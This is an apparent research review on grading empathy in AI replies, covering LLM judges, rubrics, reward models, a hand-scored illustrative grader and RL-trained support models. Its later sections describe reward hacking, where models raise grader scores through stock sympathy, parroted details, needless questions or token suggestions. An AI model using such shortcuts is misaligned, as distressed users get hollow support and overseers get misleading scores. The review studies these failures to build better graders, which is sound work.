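People wrote all the supportive replies in this study, and the researchers excluded the AI replies in the Perceived Empathy data. A Reddit reply that contains a paraphrase, validation and a gentle question may well come from someone who read the post carefully. Language models routinely include these features, so the features are much weaker evidence of attention in a model's reply. A judge that grades human replies well could still score templated AI replies too highly.

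The judge's instructions might make this worse. Before the conversation, the prompt gives several pages of guidance with examples of better and worse replies, followed by three examples scored by experts. The guidance tells the judge to look for open-ended questions, repetition of the person's own words, and validation before problem-solving. One of its model replies repeats "overwhelmed" and "running on empty" and adds that this sounds really draining. In another example, the guidance faults the question "Do you feel like you're going through depression?" because the person can answer it yes or no.

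Reply B fits this guidance well. It repeats the details about the hospice, the sister and the leave, says that the user's reaction makes sense, and ends with an open question. Reply C doesn't validate the user's reaction, repeats fewer details, and asks a question with two possible answers. A judge that followed the guidance closely would probably prefer Reply B, and communication experts with the same priorities might agree.

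### A judge prompt from October 2026

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter prompt. The paper tests whether making models warmer also makes them less accurate. To measure empathy, it has GPT-4o score each reply from 1 to 5, given the user's message.

| Score | What the reply is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the emotion, or is blunt, detached or invalidating |
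| 2 | Has minimal caring language, generic sympathy or weak validation |
| 3 | Clearly acknowledges the person and offers some support, but is somewhat generic |
| 4 | Is warm and validating, and responds to the emotional need |
| 5 | Is highly compassionate, validating, nuanced and emotionally precise |

This scale explicitly marks down generic replies, which EPITOME's levels do only in part. The phrase "emotionally precise" is also close to a requirement for situational specificity. But the scale doesn't mention questions, inferences, or whether the reply has understood the situation correctly. Under the prompt, a generic suggestion to see a professional isn't highly empathic unless it also feels warm, so enough warmth can apparently make up for being generic.

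Scored by hand, Reply A would get a 3, or a 4 from a judge who weighed its warmth more than its vagueness. Reply B would probably get a 4, because it validates and mentions the user's circumstances. Reply C is the only one that identifies the user's dilemma, but on a strict reading it can't get more than a 3, because both top scores require validation and it has none. The judge would also have no reason to credit it for asking about the prognosis.

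Shi and colleagues chose this prompt from five candidates by comparing the scores with human ratings of answers to mental health questions. The best prompt had a weighted kappa of 0.76, which suggests good agreement, but picking the best of five tends to inflate the result. As before, each answer in the comparison was also a real answer to the question it was paired with.

The researchers then ran a harder test with new replies. GPT-4o wrote two answers to the same question, one empathic and one colder, similar in length and practical content. For example, one user had packed all the forks before a move and couldn't eat their takeaway. Both answers suggested chopsticks or a neighbour, but one acknowledged the frustration and the other said that these things happen to everyone. A smaller model added a short neutral answer. Three to five people rated each answer, and the researchers checked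 how often a judge ranked the two answers in the same order as the human ratings.

| Judge | Empathic or short neutral answer | Empathic or colder answer of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.7% | 59.7% |

The judges were almost perfect when one answer was warm and the other was short and neutral. They did far worse when the answers differed only in how they treated the person's feelings, and on everyday questions such as the one about the forks, GPT-4o agreed with people just 50% of the time. The lower figures may somewhat understate the judges' ability, because the researchers counted near-ties as disagreements. The main part of the paper reports an average over both kinds of pair, about 80%, which hides this difference.

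Both answers in each pair were for the same user, so only the reply varied, not the user's situation. A judge who couldn't see the user's message could have done just as well on the easy pairs.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the judge's score depends strongly on warmth. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer the mental health questions under different instructions. When they told it to be accurate and leave out emotional language, its answers averaged 3.67. When they told it to make warmth and emotional connection its highest priority, the average rose to 4.73. When they asked for a warm, informal style with empathy specific to the user's situation, the average was 4.34. With Llama 3.1, the three averages were 3.47, 4.69 and 4.67.

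The instruction that scored highest with both models didn't ask for anything specific to the user's situation. So one general instruction, the same for every user, can raise the average by more than a point on a five-point scale. This doesn't prove that the judge rewards stock warmth, because the answers may have become more specific anyway and the instructions differed in other ways too. Shi and colleagues say future work should test whether their trained evaluators, a separate set of graders built for the same paper, capture appropriate understanding or only surface warmth, and the same question applies to their judge.

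### How to test a judge directly

Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues kept a reply fixed and changed the message above it. Lee and colleagues didn't do quite that either, since they inserted phrases into the existing replies of unrelated conversations. Changing only the message would be a cleaner test, and a cheap one. Kumar and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could run their judge again with the messages shuffled. For each reply, the result would be

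score with the true message − average score with the other messages.

As in the specificity score for replies, the subtraction removes a(y), so a judge that only rewards a gentle tone would get a difference of zero for every reply. A judge might still lower its score for any mismatch in topic while ignoring everything else the user said, so running it with no message would give a further comparison.

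For that reason, the test needs minimal pairs like those described earlier as well as shuffled messages. With shuffled messages alone, a judge could pass by checking whether the message and the reply both mention a hospice. In the minimal pairs, Reply C's score should fall when the user also mentions the nine years of silence, but not when Monday becomes Tuesday.

The test only works with replies that fit the original message better than the changed one. Reply A fits the original message and the estranged version about equally well, so a judge that gave it a 3 both times would be grading correctly.

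## How can a grader be built around these criteria?

The closest existing attempt is *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), from the company Nature Select. One language model plays the user, the model under test replies, and a judge scores the replies as the conversation continues. *EMPA* gives the judge a written account of what the user needs, so the scores don't depend on inferring those needs from the conversation.

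### Simulated users with stated needs

Each simulated user has a card describing their personality, history, current problem and needs. One card describes Lin Xiaoyue, 23, who quit her job to study for a postgraduate entrance exam and whose mock scores have stopped improving. Above all, she needs someone to recognise why she took the risk. Comfort is a medium priority, and help with the problem itself is a low one because she already has a study plan. Slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her. The researchers built more than 1,000 scenarios from real conversations and chose 30 for the main benchmark.

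Before the conversation starts, the judge rates the card on nine aspects, such as how openly the user shows their emotions. A fixed key converts these ratings into three numbers for how much the user needs understanding, emotional support and encouragement to act. The judge then rates the model's replies on the same three dimensions. It must quote the reply and give a reason for every nonzero rating. A second key converts these ratings into points.

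| Dimension | +1 | +3 | −2 | −4 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Clarifies the user's main point | Offers a perspective that changes how the user sees the problem | Ignores the main point or offers platitudes | Seriously misreads the user (−4) |
| Emotional support | Validates feelings the user has stated | Recognises deeper feelings the user hasn't stated | Sounds hollow or strikes the wrong tone | Judges the feelings or keeps repeating a formula (−5) |
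| Encouragement to act | Affirms what the user has done | Removes a psychological barrier | Lectures or gives stock encouragement | Denies the value of the user's goals (−5) |

A reply can gain and lose points on the same dimension. Repeating what the user said earns no points for understanding, so Reply B's summary would get none. The judge must also deduct points on all three dimensions for performative empathy, such as piled-up metaphors.

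The last step is arithmetic, which keeps the judge's overall impression out of the result. If n stands for the size of each need and p for the points on that dimension, the score is

(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃) / √(n₁² + n₂² + n₃²).

Each point therefore counts in proportion to the user's need for that kind of support. Suppose a user's needs for understanding, emotional support and encouragement are 4, 12 and 3, which makes the denominator 13. A reply that earns 1 point for understanding and 3 for emotional support scores (4 + 36) / 13, or 3.1. If the values for the first two needs were swapped, the same reply would score (12 + 12) / 13, or 1.8.

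After each round, the program subtracts the points from the user's needs, so comfort counts for less once the user has had plenty of it. Scoring a whole conversation can also measure the benefit of asking a question, which a one-reply test can't do because it ends before the user answers. EMPA gives no points for the question itself, but the simulated user can answer it, and a useful answer can improve the next reply.

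### EMPA's two checks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the user's needs. They rewrote the card by turning selected high priorities into low ones and adding matching preferences, such as a dislike of analysis and jargon. They then rescored 251 replies, leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. All 251 had originally scored above zero, so their scores should have fallen.

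For the other check, the researchers replaced 98 replies with ones that sounded empathic but did little for the user. These attacks used warm platitudes, motivational slogans unconnected to the context, or psychological jargon that read too much into what the user said.

| | Needs inverted | Reply replaced by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 251 | 98 |
| Mean change in score | −1.22 | −4.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.47 to −0.97 | −5.15 to −3.57 |
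| Median change | −0.17 | −4.68 |
| Scores that fell | 72.5% | 81.6% |
| Scores that hardly changed | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Inverting the needs lowered the average score from 2.61 to 1.39. But the median change was only −0.17, so a minority of large falls accounts for most of the drop in the average, and about a quarter of the scores rose. Choosing only replies that had scored above zero may also have exaggerated the fall. If the judge's ratings vary between runs, some of those replies scored higher than they usually would, and scoring them again would lower the average even with the needs unchanged. The researchers don't report a control for this.

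Another comparison suggests that most of the score's sensitivity to the user's needs comes from the formula. When the researchers replaced the formula with a weighted sum of the ratings, inverting the needs changed the average by −0.09, and 44.2% of the scores hardly moved. The judge often gave the reply much the same ratings for a user with different needs. The full score still fell because the formula uses the needs as weights. The designers intended this, but the drop is weak evidence that the judge detected when a reply no longer suited the user. With real users, someone would first have to work out what the needs are, which the formula can't do.

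The result for the attacks is stronger. Even the simple weighted sum fell in 85.9% of those pairs, so the judge's ratings did respond to the attacks. However, the judge had instructions to penalise this sort of reply, so the check partly measures whether it followed them. The paper gives only a combined result for the three kinds of attack, which could hide a weakness against warm platitudes. None of the three was like Reply B, which repeats the user's details around stock sentences.

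A third version of the score rose by 1.65 on average under attack. The results table labels this version a direct language-model judge without a rubric, but the text describes it as the strength of the ratings regardless of direction. If the text is right, a rise is unsurprising, because the heaviest deductions have a combined strength of √(4² + 5² + 5²), or 8.1, while the best reply reaches only √(3² + 3² + 3²), or 5.2. The result therefore doesn't show that the attacks would raise an ordinary judge's scores.

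The users are all simulated, and Zhang and colleagues were testing their own grader. In a small pilot, people read a card describing a character and rated the replies as if they were that character. The raters disagreed substantially, especially when they found the character hard to imagine, such as an elite climber or a person with a rare disease. The researchers reasonably decided not to treat these ratings as the truth, but this means that people haven't confirmed the grader's scores.

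### Making a reward model use the message

EMPA gives a judge criteria to look for, while a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt (here, the user's message), so the model can often predict which one people preferred from the replies alone. If the preferred reply is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer reply will be right 80% of the time.

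That illustration comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, who make the shortcut less useful by borrowing replies from other prompts. For the hospice message, the training examples would include these comparisons:

| Replies shown with the hospice message | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Its own preferred reply and its own rejected reply | The preferred reply |
| One of its own replies and one written for a burglary | Its own reply |
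| One written for a burglary and one written for a divorce | A tie |

A reply borrowed from another prompt may be long, polite and sympathetic, and may have won under that prompt, but it loses or ties under the hospice message. Over many such examples, features of the reply alone stop predicting which reply wins, so the reward model has to use the prompt.

This training raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two replies. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares replies with GPT-4's, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the replies were about 29% shorter.

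In their most relevant experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred replies in the training data. An ordinary reward model then tended to pick replies that began with the phrase, and the model trained with borrowed replies did so less. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" could be a similar shortcut in data about empathy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), a separate paper on making reward models harder to exploit, also reports that borrowing replies is effective.

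For empathy, though, a reply about a burglary would be too easy to reject, just as unrelated messages make the swap test too easy. Liu and colleagues found that their method produces 14 extra examples for every original one, and that most can be too easy for the model to learn from. They kept only examples that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong or was unsure about. An empathy grader could take its rejected replies from the other half of a minimal pair, so that a reply written for the estranged user loses to one written for the original message. The labels would need checking by hand, because a condolence written for one bereavement may suit another equally well.

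*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a test much like the shuffled-message test proposed above for judges. The researchers used a public reward model to score pairs of replies from its own training data under randomly chosen prompts. The score gaps between preferred and rejected replies stayed close to their original values, so they depended mostly on the replies.

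Their remedy is to split each gap into a part that ignores the prompt and a part that depends on it. Let g(x) be the gap between two replies under prompt x. The part that ignores the prompt is the number d for which

average of σ(g(x) − d) = ½,

where σ converts a gap into the probability of preferring one reply to the other. The average is over prompts, and a prompt counts for more if it was more likely to produce those two replies. Once d is subtracted, the model has no preference on average until it has the prompt. A simple search finds d, so no second reward model is necessary.

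As an invented example, suppose a grader scores Reply A above Reply C by 2 points under the original hospice message and by 4 under the estranged version. If the two prompts count equally, d is 3, and the part that depends on the original message is 2 − 3, or −1, which favours Reply C. The grader still prefers Reply A overall because Reply A's general advantage of 3 points is larger.

Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with a small or negative d and return pairs with a large d to the pool for later. This limits how much the model learns from pairs it can already get right without the prompt. On RewardBench, a reward model based on Llama 3 reached 82% with this method, compared with 77% for borrowed replies and 72% for ordinary training. With Mistral, the figures were 75%, 70% and 66%. The researchers caution that the two parts of a reward may not simply add up, so their estimate of the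 part that depends on the prompt can help train a grader of responsiveness but isn't accurate enough to serve as a score itself.

Neither team designed its method for empathy, and their results come from general tests of chat, safety and reasoning. A newer method shows why using the prompt isn't enough by itself. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the reply, which is close to an automatic swap test. In 87.7% of comparisons, the program matched a preferred reply more closely to the prompt than a version GPT-4o mini had rewritten in a different style. But it did no better than chance at telling preferred replies from rejected ones, since a bad reply can be just as much about the prompt as a good one. Reply B would probably do very well on this measure,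 because it repeats most of the user's message.

### An illustrative grader

The following grader combines the three tests. It is only an illustration, nobody has tried it, and the scores below are assigned by hand.

Before anyone sees a reply, people write a short file for each message. For the hospice message, it might contain:

- changes that should alter a good reply, such as nine years of silence or an offer of unlimited leave
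- a change that shouldn't, such as Tuesday instead of Monday
- missing facts that would change the advice, with their likely answers, such as whether the father has days or months
- anything the user has asked for or asked to avoid.

Writing the file in advance makes it harder for the judge to invent reasons for favouring a reply. HealthBench's physicians also decide in advance which missing details matter. Unlike EMPA's cards, the file contains no private facts about the user, so people could write one for a real message.

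The judge then makes three checks:

1. More than validation. The judge deletes validation, sympathy and repetition, quotes what is left, and says what the user could do with it.
2. Specificity. It compares what is left with the original message and a changed one, in random order and without labels. It says which message the text fits better, or that it fits both equally, and quotes the words in the message that decided it. To pass, the text has to fit the original better than at least one version with an important change, and equally well when only the day changes.
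3. Exploration. It quotes the question, takes the likely answers from the file, and writes the next reply to each. The reply passes if the next steps differ.

Deletion comes first so that a reply can't pass the specificity check just by repeating what the user said. If Reply B's summary were left in, changing the situation so that the employer offered unlimited leave would make the summary false, and the whole reply would seem to depend on the situation.

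| Check | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is left after deletion | "Please be gentle with yourself." | "How are you holding up?" | The conflict between father and job, the need to choose soon, and the question about days or months |
| More than validation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Specificity | Fail: fits the estranged version equally well | Fail: fits the estranged version equally well | Pass: assumes the user wants to be there |
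| Exploration | Fail: asks nothing | Fail: settles nothing in particular | Pass: travel tonight or negotiate leave |

Finding a question is the easy part of the last check. *StyEmp* (Fu, Chu and Kawahara, 2024) reports 94.8% accuracy for a classifier that only detects whether a reply contains an exploration in EPITOME's sense. The judge would probably make most of its mistakes when deciding whether the answer to the question matters.

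It might seem simpler to have a reward model score the reply under each message and subtract one score from the other. But scores can differ between messages for reasons unrelated to the reply. In *Poolwise* (2026), five human ratings of the replies explained only 6% to 33% of the differences in reward models' scores between prompts in one dataset, and 20% to 46% in another. If a reward model gives low scores to anything about estrangement, a fall in Reply C's score wouldn't show that it had detected the poor fit. A second reply can correct for this. With s for the score, x for the original message and x′ for the changed one, the comparison is

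[s(x, C) − s(x, A)] − [s(x′, C) − s(x′, A)].

Anything that depends only on the message cancels within each bracket, and anything specific to the reply alone cancels between the brackets. Reply A is a convenient comparison because it suits both messages equally well.

### Adding the scores or requiring a minimum

The three checks don't measure warmth, which people also want from a supportive reply. A separate judge could rate warmth from 0 to 3, and each check the reply passes could add one point.

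The fourth reply in the table below answers a slightly different message. In that message, the user also mentions that the staff expect the father to live for two or three days, so there is no need to ask.

Reply E: "I'm sorry. With only two or three days, I'd book a flight tonight and ask your manager for emergency leave on the way. You can sort out the job next week, but you may not get another chance to see him."

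| Reply | Warmth | More than validation | Specificity | Exploration | Total | Passes all three checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | No |

Reply A has the same total score as Reply E, even though Reply A fails every check. If warmth counted double, Reply A would beat Reply C by 6 points to 5. Giving warmth less weight would reduce the problem, but as long as the scores are added, enough warmth can make up for some missing content.

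EMPA's formula limits this by weighting points according to the user's needs, but doesn't prevent it. For the user with needs of 4, 12 and 3, a reply that validates the stated feelings (+1) but ignores the main point (−2) scores (12 − 8) / 13, or about 0.3. The score stays positive unless the judge also deducts points for performative empathy.

The alternative is to require a pass on every check before warmth counts. Replies A and B then get no credit for warmth. Unfortunately, neither does Reply E, because it doesn't ask a question. A model could earn the credit by adding one, but the question would delay someone whose father may die this week.

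The exploration check should therefore apply only when the file lists a missing fact that would change the advice. Under this rule, Reply E passes, and Replies A and B still fail. The people writing the file have to decide whether there is such a fact by reading only the message, because a judge that decided after reading the reply could excuse any reply that asked nothing.

If the user only wants to be heard, the other checks shouldn't apply either. The grader should check only whether the reply recognises what has happened, using an unrelated event for comparison. Reply B would pass, even with its summary. Reply A would still fail because it could be about almost anything.

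Using a minimum also makes the judge's mistakes do more damage. If each check is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a good reply passes all three only 73% of the time. Under addition, one mistaken failure lowers its score by only one point. A minimum also gives the same score to a reply that fails one check and a reply that fails all of them. A compromise would be to grade each check from 0 to 4, use the lowest applicable grade as the main score, and use warmth only to break ties. Reply A would still score badly, but a reply that was nearly specific enough would get some credit.

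### What validation would need

The grader's scores would have to agree with people's judgements to show that it works, and those people would need clear definitions to judge by. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, had an expert rate several written specifications of "digital empathy". The one they had adapted from Suh and colleagues' work scored 2 out of 5 both for clarity and for how well it connected the concept to things a person could observe. These scores suggest that even a published account of empathy can leave a grader with a lot to interpret, though they came from only one expert and may be due to the adaptation. Words like "fits" and "matters" would need definitions and borderline examples before anyone started labelling.

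People should label two kinds of pair. In the first, they read two replies to the same message and choose the more responsive one. In the second, they read one reply with two messages and say which message it fits better, or that it fits both equally well. The second kind would identify a grader that ignored the message. Some pairs should include replies like Reply B, and "equally well" should often be the right answer. EMPA's raters had trouble with unfamiliar characters, so the labellers should include people who have been through situations like those in the messages, such as caring for a dying parent.

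A separate group of messages should need no question. Some would already contain every fact that matters, others would come from people who only want acknowledgement, and others would be emergencies in which most questions waste time. This group has to be large enough to measure the grader's performance on it separately. If the grader agrees with human raters on 80% of 200 cases, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. With 40 cases, it is about 12 points, which is too wide to tell a decent grader from a mediocre one.

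The final test should use situations that the developers didn't see while building the grader. Rewording the hospice message wouldn't be enough, because the judge's instructions might already be adapted to families, illness and leave. If the developers worked on bereavement and trouble at work, they could test the grader on debt, infertility or a child's arrest. Another team could write the messages and the misleading replies. As in the regeneration test, the developers should repeat some runs with nothing changed, to see how much a reply's grade varies by chance.

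## What happens when a model is trained on such a grade?

The checks so far use replies that nobody had optimised for the grader. Reinforcement learning uses the grade as a reward and makes high-scoring replies more probable, including any that score well by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises because it has learned to exploit such mistakes. A grader that agreed well with people before training can therefore agree with them much less afterwards.

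### PARTNER and its four-part reward

*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes PARTNER, a program based on the language model GPT-2 that rewrites a supporter's reply to make it more empathic. The researchers, who also developed EPITOME, used its classifier as a reward to train PARTNER. At each step, PARTNER takes the original post and two sentences of the reply, then either stops or picks a place to insert or replace a sentence and writes the new one.

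The reward adds up four parts:

| Part | Weight | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1 | The rise in the EPITOME total, from 0 to 6, according to the classifier |
| Fluency | 10 | How probable a general language model finds the reply, per word |
| Coherence | 0.1 | The probability that the new sentence belongs with the sentences around it |
| Mutual information | 0.1 | ½ log p(reply \| post) + ½ log p(post \| reply) |

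The weights look odd because the parts have different scales. A typical PARTNER reply scores about 0.14 on fluency, which contributes about 1.4 points. Perfect coherence adds only 0.1, a tenth of one EPITOME level.

The last part of the reward, the mutual-information measure from the discussion of specificity, is meant to stop PARTNER from turning every reply into "I understand how you feel". With equal weights on its two terms, it removes only half the advantage a reply gets from being likely after any post.

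To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions without it. They measured specificity as the similarity in meaning between the words of the post and those of the reply, and diversity as the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words.

| Version | Rise in EPITOME score | Specificity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PARTNER | 1.641 | 0.9052 | 0.381 |
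| Without mutual information | 1.613 | 0.9045 | 0.386 |
| Without coherence | 1.613 | 0.9055 | 0.384 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.748 | 0.9027 | 0.424 |

Removing the mutual-information term, which was meant to keep replies specific, lowered specificity by 0.0007 and raised diversity slightly, so the term did almost nothing on these measures. For comparison, a rival model scored 0.05 lower than PARTNER on specificity, and human judges chose PARTNER as the more specific about 90% of the time. The term's weight may have been too low, or the specificity measure may be too crude, since a reply that echoes the post will score well on it.

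Human judges were slightly more favourable to the term. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred full PARTNER to the versions without mutual information or coherence for empathy about 55% of the time. The researchers say the students also preferred it for specificity, and they report the difference in empathy as statistically significant. But each comparison covered only 50 to 100 examples, so a 55% split could easily be chance unless several people judged each example.

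Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rise in the EPITOME score and lowered diversity by about 10%. Longer replies would also lower this measure of diversity, so the drop doesn't prove that PARTNER became formulaic. MIME, an older program that the researchers didn't train on this reward, is stronger evidence that a program can get most of PARTNER's gain by expressing nearly the same sympathy every time. It raised the EPITOME score by 1.21, nearly three quarters of PARTNER's gain, with about one nineteenth of PARTNER's diversity. When someone wrote that they felt nobody cared about their existence, MIME answered, "That is awful, i am sorry to hear that. I hope you feel better."

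PARTNER did write some replies that depended on the post, such as telling the same person, "It's hard to find others who can relate." But the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the gain, so the figure of 1.64 is weak evidence that the replies improved. The human comparisons are better evidence. The psychology students preferred PARTNER to all the rival programs for empathy and specificity, but 80% to 90% of the time they preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's.

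### The HAILEY trial

In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) next tested an improved version of PARTNER as a writing assistant for people. They built it into HAILEY, which suggests sentences to add or replace while a supporter types. If a supporter wrote "Don't worry!" to a person with a stressful job, HAILEY might suggest replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!"

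The researchers recruited 300 TalkLife users and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Both groups first received short empathy training. Each participant then answered ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site, where the original posters would not receive the replies. The researchers excluded posts about suicide and self-harm.

| Outcome | Who judged it | With HAILEY | Without HAILEY |
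|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which this reply was more empathic | 50 other TalkLife users | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| Average EPITOME score | The classifier | 1.77 | 1.48 |
| Share of pairs, among participants who found writing hard | TalkLife users | 49.1% | 36.0% |
| Average EPITOME score, among the same participants | The classifier | 1.74 | 1.25 |

The remaining pairs were ties. The trial's best-known result, a 19.6% increase in empathy, comes from the classifier's scores. HAILEY's suggestions come from a model trained to raise that classifier's score, and most people who consulted HAILEY inserted its sentences directly, so some increase in the score was almost guaranteed. The result from human raters is smaller but more informative. Excluding ties, they preferred the reply written with HAILEY in about 56% of pairs.

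Participants who used HAILEY more also had higher scores from the classifier, but this trend was weaker in the human judgements. The suggestions may have raised the classifier's scores more than they improved the replies. But participants chose how often to use HAILEY, so those who used it often may have differed in other ways.

Nobody judged specificity in the trial, though some participants said the suggestions weren't personal enough. One complained that "the feedback would consistently assume I've been through the same thing". EPITOME counts claims of shared experience as strong interpretations, so the reward may have encouraged PARTNER to make them. PARTNER also learned from TalkLife replies, where such claims are presumably common, so the reward may not be the only cause.

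Another 30 people could ask for the classifier's scores on their drafts instead of suggested sentences. The human and automatic results for this group conflicted, so the researchers called the effect ambiguous. The two measures can evidently disagree even when people do all the writing.

### Matching a level instead of raising it

PARTNER's reward rises with each additional sign of empathy, whether or not the situation calls for it. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EmpRL, which instead rewards a model for matching the empathy levels of a human-written reply from the EmpatheticDialogues data. Three classifiers measure those levels for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration.

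The reward is the exponential of minus the classifiers' total error, which works out as

q₁ × q₂ × q₃,

where each q is the probability the classifier gives to the human reply's level on one mechanism. If all three are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the model adds a question where the person asked nothing, and this lowers the exploration probability to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. So a closing question helps only if the person asked one too, and extra warmth can't make up for a mismatch elsewhere. A second term penalises the model for moving too far from how it wrote before this training. Without it, replies became less fluent as training went on.

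Reinforcement learning raised the match with human levels from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100. Diversity also rose, from 25.2 to 29.0 distinct word pairs per 100 words, whereas PARTNER's fell. One plausible reason is that people's replies differ in their levels, so no single combination gets the highest grade every time.

These gains are circular in the same way as PARTNER's, because the classifiers used in the reward also measured the match. Three graduate students from the research team rated EmpRL's replies 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for Llama 3 and 4.19 for GPT-3.5. They didn't rate the model before reinforcement learning, so their ratings don't show what the reward contributed.

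Ma and colleagues also found that 47% of GPT-3.5's replies restate an emotion and then expand on it, and they present EmpRL's replies as more direct. In a conversation about a well-known brand closing down, EmpRL asked, "Is there another place you can take the kids to?" That question is specific to the situation, but the reward didn't require it to be. If the human reply contained a strong interpretation, any strong interpretation from the model would match it, including one that misread the speaker. The overall match also averages the three mechanisms, so it doesn't show whether the model learned when to ask.

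The table of training labels appears to swap explorations and interpretations, since its counts for explorations almost exactly match those for interpretations in the original EPITOME data. The reward treats all three mechanisms alike, so the swap shouldn't have affected training.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

EmpRL scores one reply against one human example. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model through whole conversations with a simulated user, a language model with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes its reasons. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

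The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 500 scenarios with up to ten turns each. Some versions had to write out their thinking before each reply. The researchers also tried a more demanding simulated user, which was more reserved about its feelings and accepted fewer of the model's attempts to help. The table shows the average final emotion scores.

| Training | Tested with the ordinary user | Tested with the demanding user |
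|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | Not given |
| Ordinary user, with thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary user, without thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding user, with thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Demanding user, without thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 at the time, and its mathematical ability hardly changed. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the score measures how well the model learned to cheer up a user simulated by DeepSeek-V3. The best version scored about 20 points lower with the demanding user. Training with that user produced lower scores on both tests, perhaps because the model rarely got enough positive feedback to learn from.

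Wang and colleagues defend the emotion score by noting that it correlates with established measures, including a relationship questionnaire that Barrett-Lennard helped create. This correlation is good evidence for using the score to compare existing models, but weaker evidence for using it as a reward, because training may produce replies that raise the score without the qualities that used to accompany a high score.

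The versions trained without thinking show signs of this. The researchers say they tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Even so, one of them reached 61.7, more than four times the score before training. These versions also had instructions to be brief and casual, which may partly explain the stock phrases.

In the best version, what the researchers call deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent, and praise increased too. This category includes recognising a hidden intention, but also restating the user's problem and telling personal stories, so the increase could reflect better understanding, more paraphrasing or invented experiences. Advice specific to the user's situation remained rare. The researchers had a category for expressing willingness to listen but none for questions, so the results don't show whether the model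 learned to explore.

Two other projects report clearer failures. *PEER* (2025), another system for emotional support, produced increasingly repetitive replies late in training. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking in empathetic dialogue when the reward was a single number from a general reward model.

### Shortcuts for each criterion

Stock sympathy would be less likely to score well with a grader built on the three tests, but other shortcuts would still work. Another reply to the hospice message is an example.

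Reply F: "Your father went into a hospice on Monday, your sister wants you to fly home, and you have no leave left. That must be so hard. Maybe talk to someone at work? Is it the job or the journey that's worrying you more?"

Under the illustrative grader, deletion removes the first two sentences of Reply F. The rest includes a suggestion the user could follow, so a lenient judge would pass it on the first check. It also passes the specificity check, because it fits the original message better than the version with unlimited leave, and equally well if Monday becomes Tuesday. For the exploration check, the judge can write one next reply about leave and another about flights. Unless the judge insists on the missing facts listed in the file, Reply F passes all three checks, as Reply C does. But it doesn't identify the conflict between duty and job or ask how long the father has.

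Some of these shortcuts have already appeared when researchers trained models for other kinds of conversation. Others are only predictions.

| Criterion | Shortcut | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Repeat the user's details around stock content | Observed |
| Specificity | State a definite guess that the message doesn't support | Predicted |
| Exploration | Ask a needless question, or offer a choice between options | Observed |
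| More than validation | Add a token suggestion to every reply | Predicted |

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training models to talk like people, with a small language model as the judge. The trained models wrote overlong replies, needlessly restated details of the conversation and asked unnecessary clarifying questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to exploit the judge.

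*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports something similar in conversations with patients. Models learned to stack several questions in one reply and to phrase questions as choices between options. Reply F ends with a choice between two options, which is hard to grade because it automatically gives the judge two answers to plan for, even when neither matters much.

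A reward based on likes could have the opposite effect, since strong explorations received fewer of them on TalkLife.

The token suggestion is a prediction for supportive replies, but it resembles what models do when a reward lists things to include.

### What a checklist taught a medical model

A rubric, or list of weighted criteria like HealthBench's, can also serve as a reward in training. The three tests would work in much the same way.

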